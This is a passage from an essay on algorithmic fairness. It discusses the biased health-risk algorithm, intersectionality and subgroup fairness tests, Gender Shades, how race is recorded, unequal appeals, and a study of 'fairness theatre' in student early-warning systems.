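| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
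| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The algorithm became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

The researchers also checked whether doctors corrected the algorithm's mistakes, which is the kind of question people miss when they fall into the framing trap. They found that human review did little to fix the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

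When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They then worked together, unpaid, on a better algorithm that they hoped to include in a later version of the product. The researchers also offered other organisations free help with removing bias from health algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. The 84% reduction comes from a test on existing records, so it measures an improvement in predictions rather than in patients' care.

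### What the repair left in place

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this kind "are fixable". Their study is strong evidence that repairing one part of a system can be worthwhile, since they found a faulty part, and changing it could direct help to many patients who needed it. Hoffmann does not deny this, but her warning about the search for "bad data" might discourage people from looking for such repairs.

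But the repair would not remove the $1,801 gap. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some patients had trouble getting to a clinic or could not leave their jobs or children. They also mention discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. Some researchers trace that distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. A new target works around these problems without solving them. It also adds no places to the programme, though the extra care might narrow the gap a little for patients who get in. Even the count of chronic conditions may understate how ill Black patients are, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it.

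It is harder for Hoffmann to explain how the researchers found the fault. They had to know about unequal access to care to understand why cost was a bad measure of need, so tracing the bias to one part of the algorithm led them to the social conditions behind it. A search for a specific cause can therefore draw attention to structural injustice as well as away from it. Much depends on whether anyone acts on those conditions after repairing the algorithm.

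The health case was also unusually easy to repair. Few people would dispute that a programme for patients with complex needs should help the sickest ones, and the hospital's records contained a better measure of sickness than cost. COMPAS is much harder to repair, because courts have no better record of crime than arrests. People also disagree about what courts should do with a prediction of crime, even an accurate one.

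Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give two warning signs that a technical solution may be the wrong choice. One is that a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences almost everything in the data. The other is that people have changed their behaviour in ways that defeated earlier attempts to fix the bias. In such cases, they write, an algorithm would "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". They mention predictive policing, where a more accurate model would leave many of the ethical problems unsolved.

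### Does the law still need a culprit?

Freeman's account of fault does not fit all of US law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed workers to bring disparate impact claims without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. Freeman knew that courts sometimes went beyond the perpetrator perspective, but he thought they did so mainly when ordering remedies, and that it eventually prevailed there too.

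Disparate impact claims require causation but not fault. Under Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991, a worker must identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes the disparity. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the worker may challenge the whole process as one practice. That helps when an employer uses an algorithm that is hard to take apart, but the claim still cannot address the schools or housing that shaped the applicants' chances. Engineers who blame bad data also look for a cause without assigning fault, so Hoffmann's comparison between law and computing works better for this part of the law than for the intentional discrimination that Freeman mostly discusses.

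The four-fifths rule is only the first step in such a case. Selbst and colleagues explain that even if the employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have discriminated less.

These rules cover employment, not health care, but they give an idea of how a similar challenge to the health algorithm might have gone. Under the four-fifths rule, the challenge would have failed at the start, because the hospital selected Black patients at a higher rate than White patients. A challenger would have had to persuade the court to compare equally sick patients instead. The hospital could have replied that predicting costs served its aim of saving money, and the challenger could have proposed predicting chronic conditions. If the challenger had won, the court could have ordered the hospital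 to change what the algorithm predicted, but it could not have ordered anyone to make clinics easier to reach, because the lack of transport was not part of the practice being challenged.

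## Would comparing more groups solve the problem?

In 1976 a US federal court ruled against five Black women who had sued General Motors over its layoffs. The company laid off its newest workers first. It had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later recession. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) uses the case, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, to show how people can be overlooked and harmed by single-axis thinking, which considers race and sex separately.

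The court considered sex and race separately. Because General Motors had employed women for years before 1964, the court saw no past sex discrimination for the layoffs to carry forward, but those women were white. The court dismissed the race claim too, and advised the five plaintiffs to join another race case against the company. They answered that this would defeat the purpose of their suit, which was about Black women specifically. The court would not let them combine the two grounds. It worried that new protected classes would multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", the same mathematics that computer scientists took up four decades later.

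In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the courts made the opposite mistake. A Black woman who said the company had passed her over for promotion wanted to represent all its female employees. The courts refused, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and might not represent white women well. She then had to prove her case with figures on only the Black women the court considered qualified, a group so small that almost any shortfall could look like chance. Black women held at most 2.2% of first-level supervisor jobs, while white men held more than 70%. The court still found too little evidence of discrimination, partly because two more promotions would have given Black women their expected share.

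Crenshaw notes that, unlike the court in *DeGraffenreid*, some courts, including a federal appeals court in 1980, held that Title VII does protect Black women. Even so, plaintiffs with more than one claim have done badly. *Intersectionality and Title VII* (2015) cites a sample of summary judgment decisions, collected by the legal scholar Minna Kotkin, in which employers won 96% of cases with multiple claims and 73% of employment discrimination cases in general. The comparison is only suggestive, since some plaintiffs may add claims because their cases are weak.

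### The basement

Intersectionality is Crenshaw's account of how institutions place people where several categories meet, in a position that no single category describes. Her best-known image for it is a crossroads, where cars coming from one direction or several can cause an accident. Hoffmann prefers another of Crenshaw's images, which Hoffmann thinks readers often overlook.

Crenshaw asks readers to imagine a basement that holds everyone who is disadvantaged by race, sex, class, sexuality, age or disability. They stand on one another's shoulders, with people who have every disadvantage at the bottom and people who have only one at the top, their heads touching the ceiling. People with no disadvantages are in the room above. They open a hatch, but admit only those who can say that they would be upstairs "but for" the ceiling. A white woman can say this if her sex is her only disadvantage,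 and so can a Black man if his only disadvantage is his race. A Black woman usually cannot, because she is disadvantaged by both, so she stays below unless she can pass as a member of one of the groups near the hatch. For Hoffmann, the image shows that the law helps to arrange people in a hierarchy when it decides whom to help.

Crenshaw rejects the idea that each disadvantage adds a fixed amount to the others, although the stack of bodies might suggest it. Black women may suffer the same discrimination as white women, the same as Black men, or both together, but they may also suffer discrimination that neither of the other groups does. A factory might hire men of any race for the shop floor and only white women for the office. Being Black wouldn't hurt a man's chances of being hired there, and being a woman wouldn't hurt a white person's. Adding those two effects together would give no disadvantage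 for Black women, yet none of them could get a job at the factory.

### Passing every test but one

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a statistical version of the problem. A system assesses equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and accepts only Black men and white women. With 100 people in each group, the results are:

| Accepted | Men | Women | Acceptance rate by race |
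|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Acceptance rate by sex | 50% | 50% | |

The system satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex. If half the people in each of the four groups merit acceptance, it also satisfies equal opportunity for both attributes. Yet it accepts no one from two of the groups. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and point out that it can happen by accident.

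One of the two excluded groups is white men, so the example shows how averages can hide an exclusion, but nothing about hierarchy. The arithmetic would be the same for left-handed and right-handed people from two towns. Crenshaw's argument, however, is about groups that particular institutions have kept down.

Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes later experiments in which common methods for making algorithms fairer often passed tests on single attributes but still treated groups defined by combinations of attributes very unequally.

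Kearns and colleagues propose to test a large collection of groups at once. For each group g in the collection, α(g) is the group's share of the population, and β(g) is the gap between the rate of favourable decisions in the group and the rate in the whole population. The system satisfies subgroup fairness, in the version based on demographic parity, if

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ, for every group g in the collection

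where γ is a limit that the auditor chooses. In the example above, Black women make up a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below the overall rate. The product is 0.125, which would break any reasonable limit.

Multiplying by the group's share makes the test much more lenient towards gaps that affect small groups. Suppose the limit is 0.005. If a group makes up 1% of the population and has a gap of 40 points, it scores 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, and the system passes. If a group makes up half the population and has a gap of 2 points, it scores 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, and the system fails. In a population of 100,000, the small group gets 400 fewer favourable decisions than it would without the gap, and the large group gets 1,000 fewer. The test measures how many decisions a disparity affects across the population, so it gives little protection to members of the small group,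 even though they face far worse odds.

Weighting gaps by group size makes statistical sense because large gaps in small groups often arise by chance. An auditor could catch the small group by setting the limit just below 0.004, but then a gap of only 0.8 points in a group that makes up half the population would also count as a violation. The woman who sued Hughes Helicopters faced much the same difficulty.

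### Finding the worst-treated group

An auditor cannot protect every conceivable group, because any imperfect system is unfair to the group made up of everyone it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues point this out and therefore test only groups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes, such as "women over 60 with a disability". There are still too many of these groups to check one by one, since their number grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

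Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. An auditor trains a model to predict the system's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If the model does clearly better than guessing, the people it picks out form a group that the system treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that the two problems are equally hard, and some versions of the prediction problem have no known fast solution. In practice, though, ordinary learning methods often solve such problems well enough.

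They then use the search to build fairer systems. One algorithm, the Auditor, looks for the group with the worst violation, and another, the Learner, adjusts the decisions to reduce it while keeping errors low. The two algorithms take turns until neither can improve much on its last step. In a test on a data set about communities and crime, the method roughly equalised false positive rates across groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes, and the predictions were still useful.

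### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used a much simpler method and only four groups. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify faces in photographs as male or female.

The standard test sets could hide failures. In one, a US government benchmark, about 80% of the people were lighter-skinned, and darker-skinned women made up 4.4%. A program that misclassified a third of those women and nobody else would still have been right more than 98% of the time.

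Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and people of the same race can look very different. The table shows the lowest and highest error rates among the three programs.

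| Group | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% |

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) links these results to Crenshaw's point that discrimination against Black women can be more than the sum of racism and sexism. The results support this point because the highest error rates for lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men add up to 19.1%, which is less than the lowest rate for darker-skinned women.

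These figures describe products from before 2018, which the companies soon changed. Hoffmann (2020) reports in *Terms of inclusion* that Microsoft quickly announced "significant improvements" in recognising gender across skin tones. IBM released what was then the largest available set of faces with an equal distribution of skin tones, genders and ages. In 2020 IBM said it intended to stop working on facial recognition.

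### Better recognition, for what?

Hoffmann thinks subgroup fairness and Gender Shades both improve on single-axis tests, but that neither is intersectional in Crenshaw's sense. She argues that intersectionality requires an account of how institutions create categories and rank the people in them, rather than "randomly combining infinite variables" to see which disadvantages appear. She gives Gender Shades some credit for showing that a system's own labels can help produce differences between groups. But she argues that more balanced data would do nothing about the injustices that come from how institutions use facial recognition.

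Her description is unfair to Kearns and colleagues, who search only groups defined by protected attributes and explain why searching arbitrary groups would be pointless. It is also incomplete for Gender Shades, in which Buolamwini and Gebru discuss police use of facial recognition at some length, including a finding that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face searches. They want outsiders to monitor how police use the technology as well as how accurate it is. Hoffmann acknowledges that both researchers had raised such concerns elsewhere.

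A simple example shows that the objection itself is sound. Suppose a town has equal numbers of Black and white residents. The police run 3,000 face searches on Black residents and 1,000 on white residents, and the software produces a wrong match in 1% of searches in each group. The error rates are equal, but 30 Black residents and 10 white residents become suspects by mistake. Perfect software would prevent these mistakes, but the police would still search Black residents three times as often.

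In her 2020 paper, Hoffmann argues that including more people in a system can make things worse. She uses the term "data violence" for the material, symbolic and other harms that data technologies and the organisations behind them inflict. In some of her examples, which predate computers, a more complete count made people easier to find. The US government used special censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee peoples to prepare to force them off their land, and census data later helped officials intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

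Hoffmann mainly criticizes how companies talk about inclusion. A company admits that its product has harmed some group and promises a more inclusive version. The discussion then turns to how to improve the product, and people stop asking whether the company should make it at all. The company's own engineers become the experts on the solution, and the company may gain valuable data. For instance, the dating app Tinder added more gender options after reports that users were harassing transgender people, but she thought it had mostly left those people to manage their own safety. She also mentions a project to diversify facial recognition data, for which low-wage workers secretly photographed homeless people and students.

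Hoffmann describes her choice of documents as selective, and she does not test whether talk of inclusion weakens opposition. She reports in a footnote a small piece of evidence against a strong version of her claim. IBM responded to Gender Shades with more inclusive data, but it still left the facial recognition field two years later, in 2020.

Whether people benefit from a more accurate system also depends on what it does to them. Buolamwini and Gebru mention software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, as accurately as specialists do. If it works poorly on dark skin, patients with dark skin have a strong interest in better data. But people who expect the police to use facial recognition against them may reasonably prefer that it fail to recognise them.

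### What is a racial category?

Subgroup tests build more categories from existing ones, so they inherit any problems with the originals. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) object that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like blood type. Hanna and colleagues regard race as a relation created by institutions and history. Being a tenant is also a relation of this kind, since nobody could be one without landlords and leases.

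One practical consequence is that "race" can mean several measurable things, which may differ for the same person. Hanna and colleagues adapt a list of them from the sociologist Wendy Roth:

- the race someone identifies with when free to give any answer
- the box they tick on an official form
- the race other people take them to be
- the race they believe other people take them to be
- physical features such as skin colour and hair texture

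Each way of recording race suits different questions. If a landlord turns people away on sight, the race the landlord perceives matters more than the race applicants report, so a housing audit based on official forms could miss some of the discrimination. The race people report can also change with their circumstances. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people who had become unemployed or gone to prison were more likely to describe themselves as belonging to a darker group. The race recorded in a court's data might then depend partly on how courts had treated people earlier.

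The COMPAS dispute shows how little attention researchers have paid to the way race is recorded. Every calculation in the dispute relied on the race Broward County had recorded for each defendant. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the ProPublica reporters how the county had determined each person's race, he said he did not know. Officials might have asked defendants, copied state records or judged by appearance.

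Hanna and colleagues add that group metrics treat racial groups as interchangeable. The formula for demographic parity stays the same if groups a and b are swapped, so it cannot represent the fact that one group enslaved the other. They also consider some systems plainly suspect before anyone compares groups. They cite a survey of 13 US jurisdictions with predictive policing, nine of which had used data from periods when their police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

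They do not argue against using racial categories. They reject a proposal to replace race with categories that an algorithm derives from patterns of segregation, because race "does exist in the world" as a social fact with real effects. They also support reporting a system's results separately for each group, as long as researchers explain which aspect of race they measured and why.

### How fairness researchers use intersectionality

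Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, examined how computer scientists had interpreted Crenshaw's idea. They selected 30 papers on intersectionality and machine learning from AI conferences, journals and books, and checked each for six themes that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge consider central to intersectionality. They asked three or four questions about each theme, such as whether the paper mentioned power, and counted the theme as covered if the answer to any of them was yes.

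| Theme | Share of papers that covered it |
|---|---|
| Complexity | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relations between groups and structures | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

The standard was low, and only 7% of the papers answered three or more questions about relations between groups and structures. Ovalle and colleagues concluded that researchers "overwhelmingly reduce intersectionality to optimizing for fairness metrics over demographic subgroups". Some papers discussed power at the start and never returned to it.

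Three people assessed 11 of the papers in the review, but only one person assessed some of the other 19. A search for the word "intersectionality" would also miss researchers who study power without using that word. Despite these limits, the review gives Hoffmann's argument some of the support that her own "cursory survey" could not. Several of the papers based their definition of fairness on antidiscrimination rules, including the four-fifths rule, even though they cited the article in which Crenshaw explains how antidiscrimination law failed Black women.

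### Which groups should count?

Kong argues that subgroup parity faces a dilemma. If researchers try to protect every combination of attributes, they will never finish. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion groups, most of them nearly empty, and further division would eventually leave only individuals. If researchers stop earlier, they leave some groups out, which is the fault they set out to correct. Kearns and colleagues consider only groups large enough for reliable statistics. Kong replies that some groups are scarce in the data because they are oppressed, so the rule may exclude people who most need protection.

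In one imaginary example, a hiring system learns from 25 years of company records to favour white men over Asian women. It also learns to favour Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees over Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. Either pattern could be a coincidence. Anyone who thinks the first deserves correction more than the second must be relying on knowledge of discrimination that the company's records don't contain.

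Some people do not appear in the data as a group. Kong discusses what happens to Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design scholar, at airport security. An officer must press a button for male or female before each body scan, and the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious whichever the officer chooses. An auditor could not compute a false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers, because the scanner has no such category. Similarly, in *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the programs' division of people into male and female, but had to use it themselves to measure the errors.

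Kong's dilemma shows that statistics alone cannot determine which groups matter, but the choice need not be arbitrary. An auditor in the United States can cite a long record of exclusion as a reason to look at Black women, and has no comparable reason to look at graduates of West Coast universities. Kong proposes starting with how racism, sexism and other kinds of oppression combine, but researchers would still have to decide which kinds to study first.

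Kong's other main objection is to parity itself. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a subject in which few Black women hold doctorates. An admissions algorithm that accepted a third of each group would admit ten white men and one Black woman, which would barely change the subject's racial and gender makeup. Kong thinks fairness might require admitting two or all three of the women. On this view, removing bias from an algorithm achieves only "weak" fairness, while "strong" fairness means using algorithms to challenge oppression. For instance, a tool that predicts reoffending might help courts decide who needs support instead of whom to lock up. Someone who thinks applicants should have equal chances whatever their group will reject Kong's view of the admissions example, and dividing the applicants into finer groups would not settle that disagreement.

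Defenders of subgroup tests have a strong reply to most of these criticisms, which is that nobody can count anything without first choosing categories. The critics largely accept this. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to choose racial categories more carefully, and Ovalle and colleagues say they do not reject subgroup fairness. The categories in *Gender Shades* were crude, but they revealed a failure that overall accuracy had hidden, and at least two companies responded. Even Crenshaw's case against General Motors relies on a subgroup count, since its most damaging fact is that the company had hired no Black women before 1964.

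In the General Motors case, an auditor who compared layoffs among Black women, Black men, white women and white men would probably have noticed that something was wrong. General Motors could have replied that it treated everyone with the same length of service alike. If the auditor had then compared only workers hired in the same year, the gap would have disappeared, because the company applied its seniority rule consistently. To see why the rule was unjust, the auditor would have had to look beyond the layoff figures and ask why no Black woman had worked there long enough to be safe from layoff.

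## What is missed when only disadvantage is examined?

The seniority rule at General Motors also protected the longest-serving workers. They had earned their seniority, but in jobs that Black women could not get. Someone who studied only the women who lost their jobs might never ask about that protection.

Hoffmann thinks fairness researchers often examine only disadvantage, and so overlook how advantage comes to seem normal. She draws on Crenshaw's point that race and sex are usually noticed in discrimination cases only when they count against someone, so the benefits of being white or male go unmentioned. She also cites the legal scholar Barbara Flagg, who wrote in 1993 that white people tend not to notice which of their norms and experiences are specific to white people. Hoffmann adds that focusing on disadvantage encourages a patronising attitude towards the people at the bottom of a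 hierarchy and hides the differences among them.

### Three computing papers

Hoffmann supports this claim with short readings of three papers. Friedman and Nissenbaum's opening example, the airline booking software, gave an advantage to the airline that owned it. Hoffmann points out that the rest of their paper discusses systematic disadvantage, and calls the shift "subtle, but consequential".

A change of emphasis within one paper is weak evidence about a whole field, but the example shows what such a change can lead people to miss. An investigator who looked only at disadvantage would count the bookings that rival airlines lost, and might recommend compensation. Examining advantage would lead the investigator to ask why one airline controlled the screen on which its rivals had to sell their flights, and perhaps to recommend taking that control away.

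Hoffmann's next example is *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the term "disparate mistreatment" for cases where a system makes mistakes at different rates for different groups. Hoffmann objects that its only aim is to stop a group from being put at "an unfair disadvantage". She blames this on an assumption that social categories are a fixed "ground truth".

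Hoffmann misreads the phrase "ground truth", which Zafar and colleagues use to mean evidence of whether a past decision was correct, such as whether a pedestrian whom the police stopped was carrying a weapon. Their definition of disparate mistreatment also covers unfair advantages. In one of their examples, a system picks out both of the armed men but only one of the two armed women, and treats unarmed men and women alike. They count this as disparate mistreatment, although the difference affects only the armed woman who isn't stopped, and it benefits her.

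Another passage in their paper supports Hoffmann better. They write that when ground truth is available, outcomes that disproportionately benefit some groups "can be justified and explained" by it. They would not rely on this in hiring or lending, where prejudiced people may have made the past decisions. But a record can be accurate and still reflect an unfair advantage. For example, a firm might promote sales staff who meet a target, which 60% of the men and 40% of the women do. The sales figures are correct, so the gap in promotions seems justified. An auditor who asked what was holding the women back might recommend training. Asking instead how so many men had met the target might reveal that managers gave men the best clients.

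Hoffmann's last example is the equalized odds metric, which Hardt and colleagues present as a definition of "non-discrimination". She calls the term "painfully neutral" and says that approaches of this kind lead to solutions that are "at best, reactive and superficial". Hardt and colleagues claim less for their metric than this criticism suggests. They write that neither satisfying nor violating it proves whether a system is fair, and they offer it as a way to find problems that need further investigation.

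Hardt, Price and Srebro also measure the lender's advantage, which Hoffmann does not mention. Using US credit scores, they estimate that a lender with a single cut-off for all races would make 99.3% of the highest possible profit. Equal opportunity would reduce this to 92.8%, equalized odds to 80.2% and demographic parity to 69.8%. The lost profit gives the lender an incentive to collect better data. Equalized odds also removes a benefit that white borrowers get from scores that predict their behaviour more accurately.

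### Equal errors with unequal consequences

Hoffmann's point that equal error rates can hide unequal consequences applies to penalties as well as loans. Suppose a benefits agency uses an algorithm to detect fraud. Two groups each contain 1,000 honest claimants, and the algorithm wrongly flags 10% of each group. The agency stops payments to everyone flagged and restores them to anyone who wins an appeal.

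| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Payments restored on appeal | 80 | 30 |
| Still penalised | 20 | 70 |

The false positive rates are equal, but after appeals the error rates are 2% for Group A and 7% for Group B, so an honest member of Group B is three and a half times as likely to lose their benefits permanently. As with the bank's refused borrowers, these figures do not show why. Perhaps everyone appeals and the panel believes Group A more often. Or perhaps the panel upholds 80% of appeals from both groups, but fewer than four in ten wrongly flagged people in Group B appeal. Both explanations fit the figures, but only the first would be a reason to replace panel members.

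The agency could equalise the final results by changing only the algorithm, but it would have to cut Group B's false positives from 100 to about 29. The algorithm would then violate equalized odds, and the appeals system would remain as unequal. A simpler solution might be for staff to check every flag before they stop any payments. If they caught 80% of the mistakes in each group, 20 honest people in each would lose their benefits. Group A's advantage came from the rule that a penalty stands until somebody objects, which favours people who are good at appealing.

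*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists several of the many things that can prevent people from objecting to an algorithm's decision. They may not know why the algorithm decided against them, may have no evidence to challenge its reasons, or may have nowhere to appeal. Even if they can appeal, the reviewers may have no clear standards, or may admit a mistake without correcting the record. A claimant with a lawyer can overcome some of these obstacles.

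Mathematical work on fairness usually leaves out such consequences. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) includes them by modelling how people change their behaviour in response to rewards and penalties. Error rates can then be equal across groups while predictive parity also holds, but only if the same decision carries different rewards or penalties for different groups. The usual impossibility theorems do not represent this kind of unequal treatment.

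Real evidence of unequal appeals comes from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county estimates each home's value to set its property tax, and owners can appeal the estimate. Avenancio-León and Howard (2021), in *The Assessment Gap*, found that minority homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and typically got a smaller reduction if they won. The University of Utah's summary of the research, *Racial inequalities in property taxation*, reports that Black owners were 7% less likely to appeal and 3.3% less likely to win. These differences are far smaller than in the benefits example, but they are in the direction Hoffmann predicts.

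Unequal appeals need not cancel out the benefits of a better algorithm. The county used to overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid more than their share of tax. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) estimates that the machine-learning system the county introduced in Chicago in 2021 removed about half of this distortion. For a $200,000 home, the saving might be about $660 a year relative to a $543,000 home. The estimates are almost the same when they use home values after appeals. But they measure how much the new system changed the distortion, so they would miss any inequality in appeals that was the same before and after 2021.

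### Fairness theatre

Looking at both sides of a gap is especially important when someone tries to close it. In *Fairness Theatre*, Kelly McConvey and three colleagues used 168,550 records of new students at a public college in Ontario to test six ways of making predictions fairer. The college uses an early warning system to predict which students will complete their programmes in the time allowed, and its advisors contact those who seem likely to fail. Colleges usually buy such systems from vendors and cannot change the model, so they can only adjust its predictions afterwards.

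McConvey and colleagues could not experiment on the college's system, so they trained a similar model on the college's data. They treated it as if they could not see inside it and tested the six methods on 42,138 set-aside records. A positive prediction here means that a student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no advisor contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an advisor's time. The table shows the results of trying to make predictions fairer between domestic and international students, with the domestic figure first in each pair of percentages.

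| Method | How it works | Predictions changed | Predicted to succeed | Struggling students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | | | 75.6%, 91.6% | 43.8%, 56.3% |
| GetFair | Moves a single cut-off for everyone | 942 | 79.4%, 91.6% | 49.9%, 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Fits a small extra model to each group's scores | 0 | 75.6%, 91.6% | 43.8%, 56.3% |
| Reject option | Changes uncertain predictions to favour a group labelled deprived | 1,141 | 71.3%, 92.1% | 38.4%, 58.2% |
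| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that get a high bias score | 76 | 75.6%, 91.2% | 43.8%, 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces predictions that seem to depend on a student's group | 706 | 75.6%, 95.6% | 43.8%, 77.3% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a cut-off for each group so that about half are predicted to succeed | 15,485 | 47.0%, 43.6% | 16.4%, 8.7% |

None of the methods gave consistent improvements. Two of them changed little or nothing for most students. Group-balanced conformal prediction came closest to demographic parity and missed the fewest struggling students, but it flagged more than half of all students. With 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would need to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

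The researchers use "fairness theatre" to describe adjustments that make the metrics on a college's dashboard look fairer while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. The clearest example came when they adjusted for gender. Before the adjustment, the model correctly predicted success for 96.6% of the women who succeeded and 93.1% of the men who did. Adjusting the model with bias scores raised both figures to more than 99%, which almost achieved equal opportunity, but it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling students whom the system missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. A college can cause this unintentionally by trying to improve the one number it can see.

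The reject option and bias mitigation failed in another way. Both need one group to be labelled as disadvantaged, and the researchers had programmed them to choose the smallest group. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students, so both methods widened the gap. All 706 predictions that bias mitigation changed were for international students.

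McConvey and colleagues describe the international students as "already-advantaged", but they mean only that the model predicted success for more of them. A struggling student gains nothing from that prediction. Before bias mitigation, the model already missed a larger share of struggling international students than of struggling domestic ones, and mitigation raised the international students' share from 56.3% to 77.3%. Mitigation therefore favoured international students on the metric but made struggling ones less likely to get help.

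The researchers then ran both methods again, this time labelling the group with the lowest rate of positive predictions as disadvantaged. The reject option now narrowed the gap from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but missed more struggling domestic students than before. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because the researchers' version could only correct a minority. They do not claim that the new rule was right either. A low rate of positive predictions does not show why a group is behind or what help its members need.

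The study has important limits:

- It covers one college and a copy of its system, so the exact error rates may not apply to the real one.
- The rule about group size was the researchers' own choice when they adapted the methods, so it does not show that colleges or vendors use such a rule.
- The data did not include race or disability, and the researchers did not examine combinations of attributes.
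- The college counted students who transferred elsewhere or left for lack of money as unsuccessful, along with those who failed.
- The researchers worked with old records and did not observe how students or advisors would respond.
- They could not tell whether international students had higher predictions because of bias, selective admissions or better support.

Even so, the two reruns show that a correction can depend on someone's guess about which group is ahead, and that a college cannot use a fairness metric to check whether the guess was right.

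### What does looking at advantage add?

The simplest objection to Hoffmann is that advantage and disadvantage describe the same gap. If a bank approves 50% of one group and 32% of another, the difference is 18 points whichever group one starts with. Any metric that compares two groups already includes the better-off one, so her complaint has to be about how people explain the gap, which rules they leave in place and whom they treat as normal.

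The metrics help least with explaining disparities. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary lenders. One uses applicants' financial activity together with something that reveals their group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. The other uses only applicants' wealth, which directly affects whether they can repay, and one group is wealthier. They choose the numbers so that group, score and repayment have the same statistical relationship in both cases. No test based on those three things can therefore distinguish a lender that profiles people by ancestry from one that responds to unequal wealth. To understand the second case, an investigator would have to ask how one group became wealthier.

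Cook County shows how rules can hide an advantage. Owners of overvalued homes have a reason to appeal, while owners of undervalued homes benefit from keeping quiet, so appeals bring only the overvalued homes to the county's attention. According to the University of Utah summary, both errors arose because assessors gave less weight than buyers do to features of a neighbourhood such as its income, which lowered the average white owner's tax and raised the average minority owner's. Helping minority owners to appeal would address only the overvaluation, whereas correcting the valuations addresses both errors. The new system in Chicago worked partly because it used finer data on location. This example only partly supports Hoffmann's argument, since the correction was a more accurate algorithm, and she expects little from technical repairs of that kind.

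A gap also does not show which group's treatment should change. Liu notes that the $660 saving assumes the more expensive home's assessment stayed the same. If the county narrowed the gap by raising the assessments of expensive homes instead, the owner of the cheaper home would save less. Closing a gap may even make one group worse off without helping the other.

Norms are harder to measure, but the college's definition of success helps show what Hoffmann means. The college counts students as successful only if they finish within the time allowed, so a student who leaves to earn money has failed. Students with family support and no children to look after can meet that standard most easily. An auditor could compare completion rates for years without asking why the college had organised its programmes around such students.

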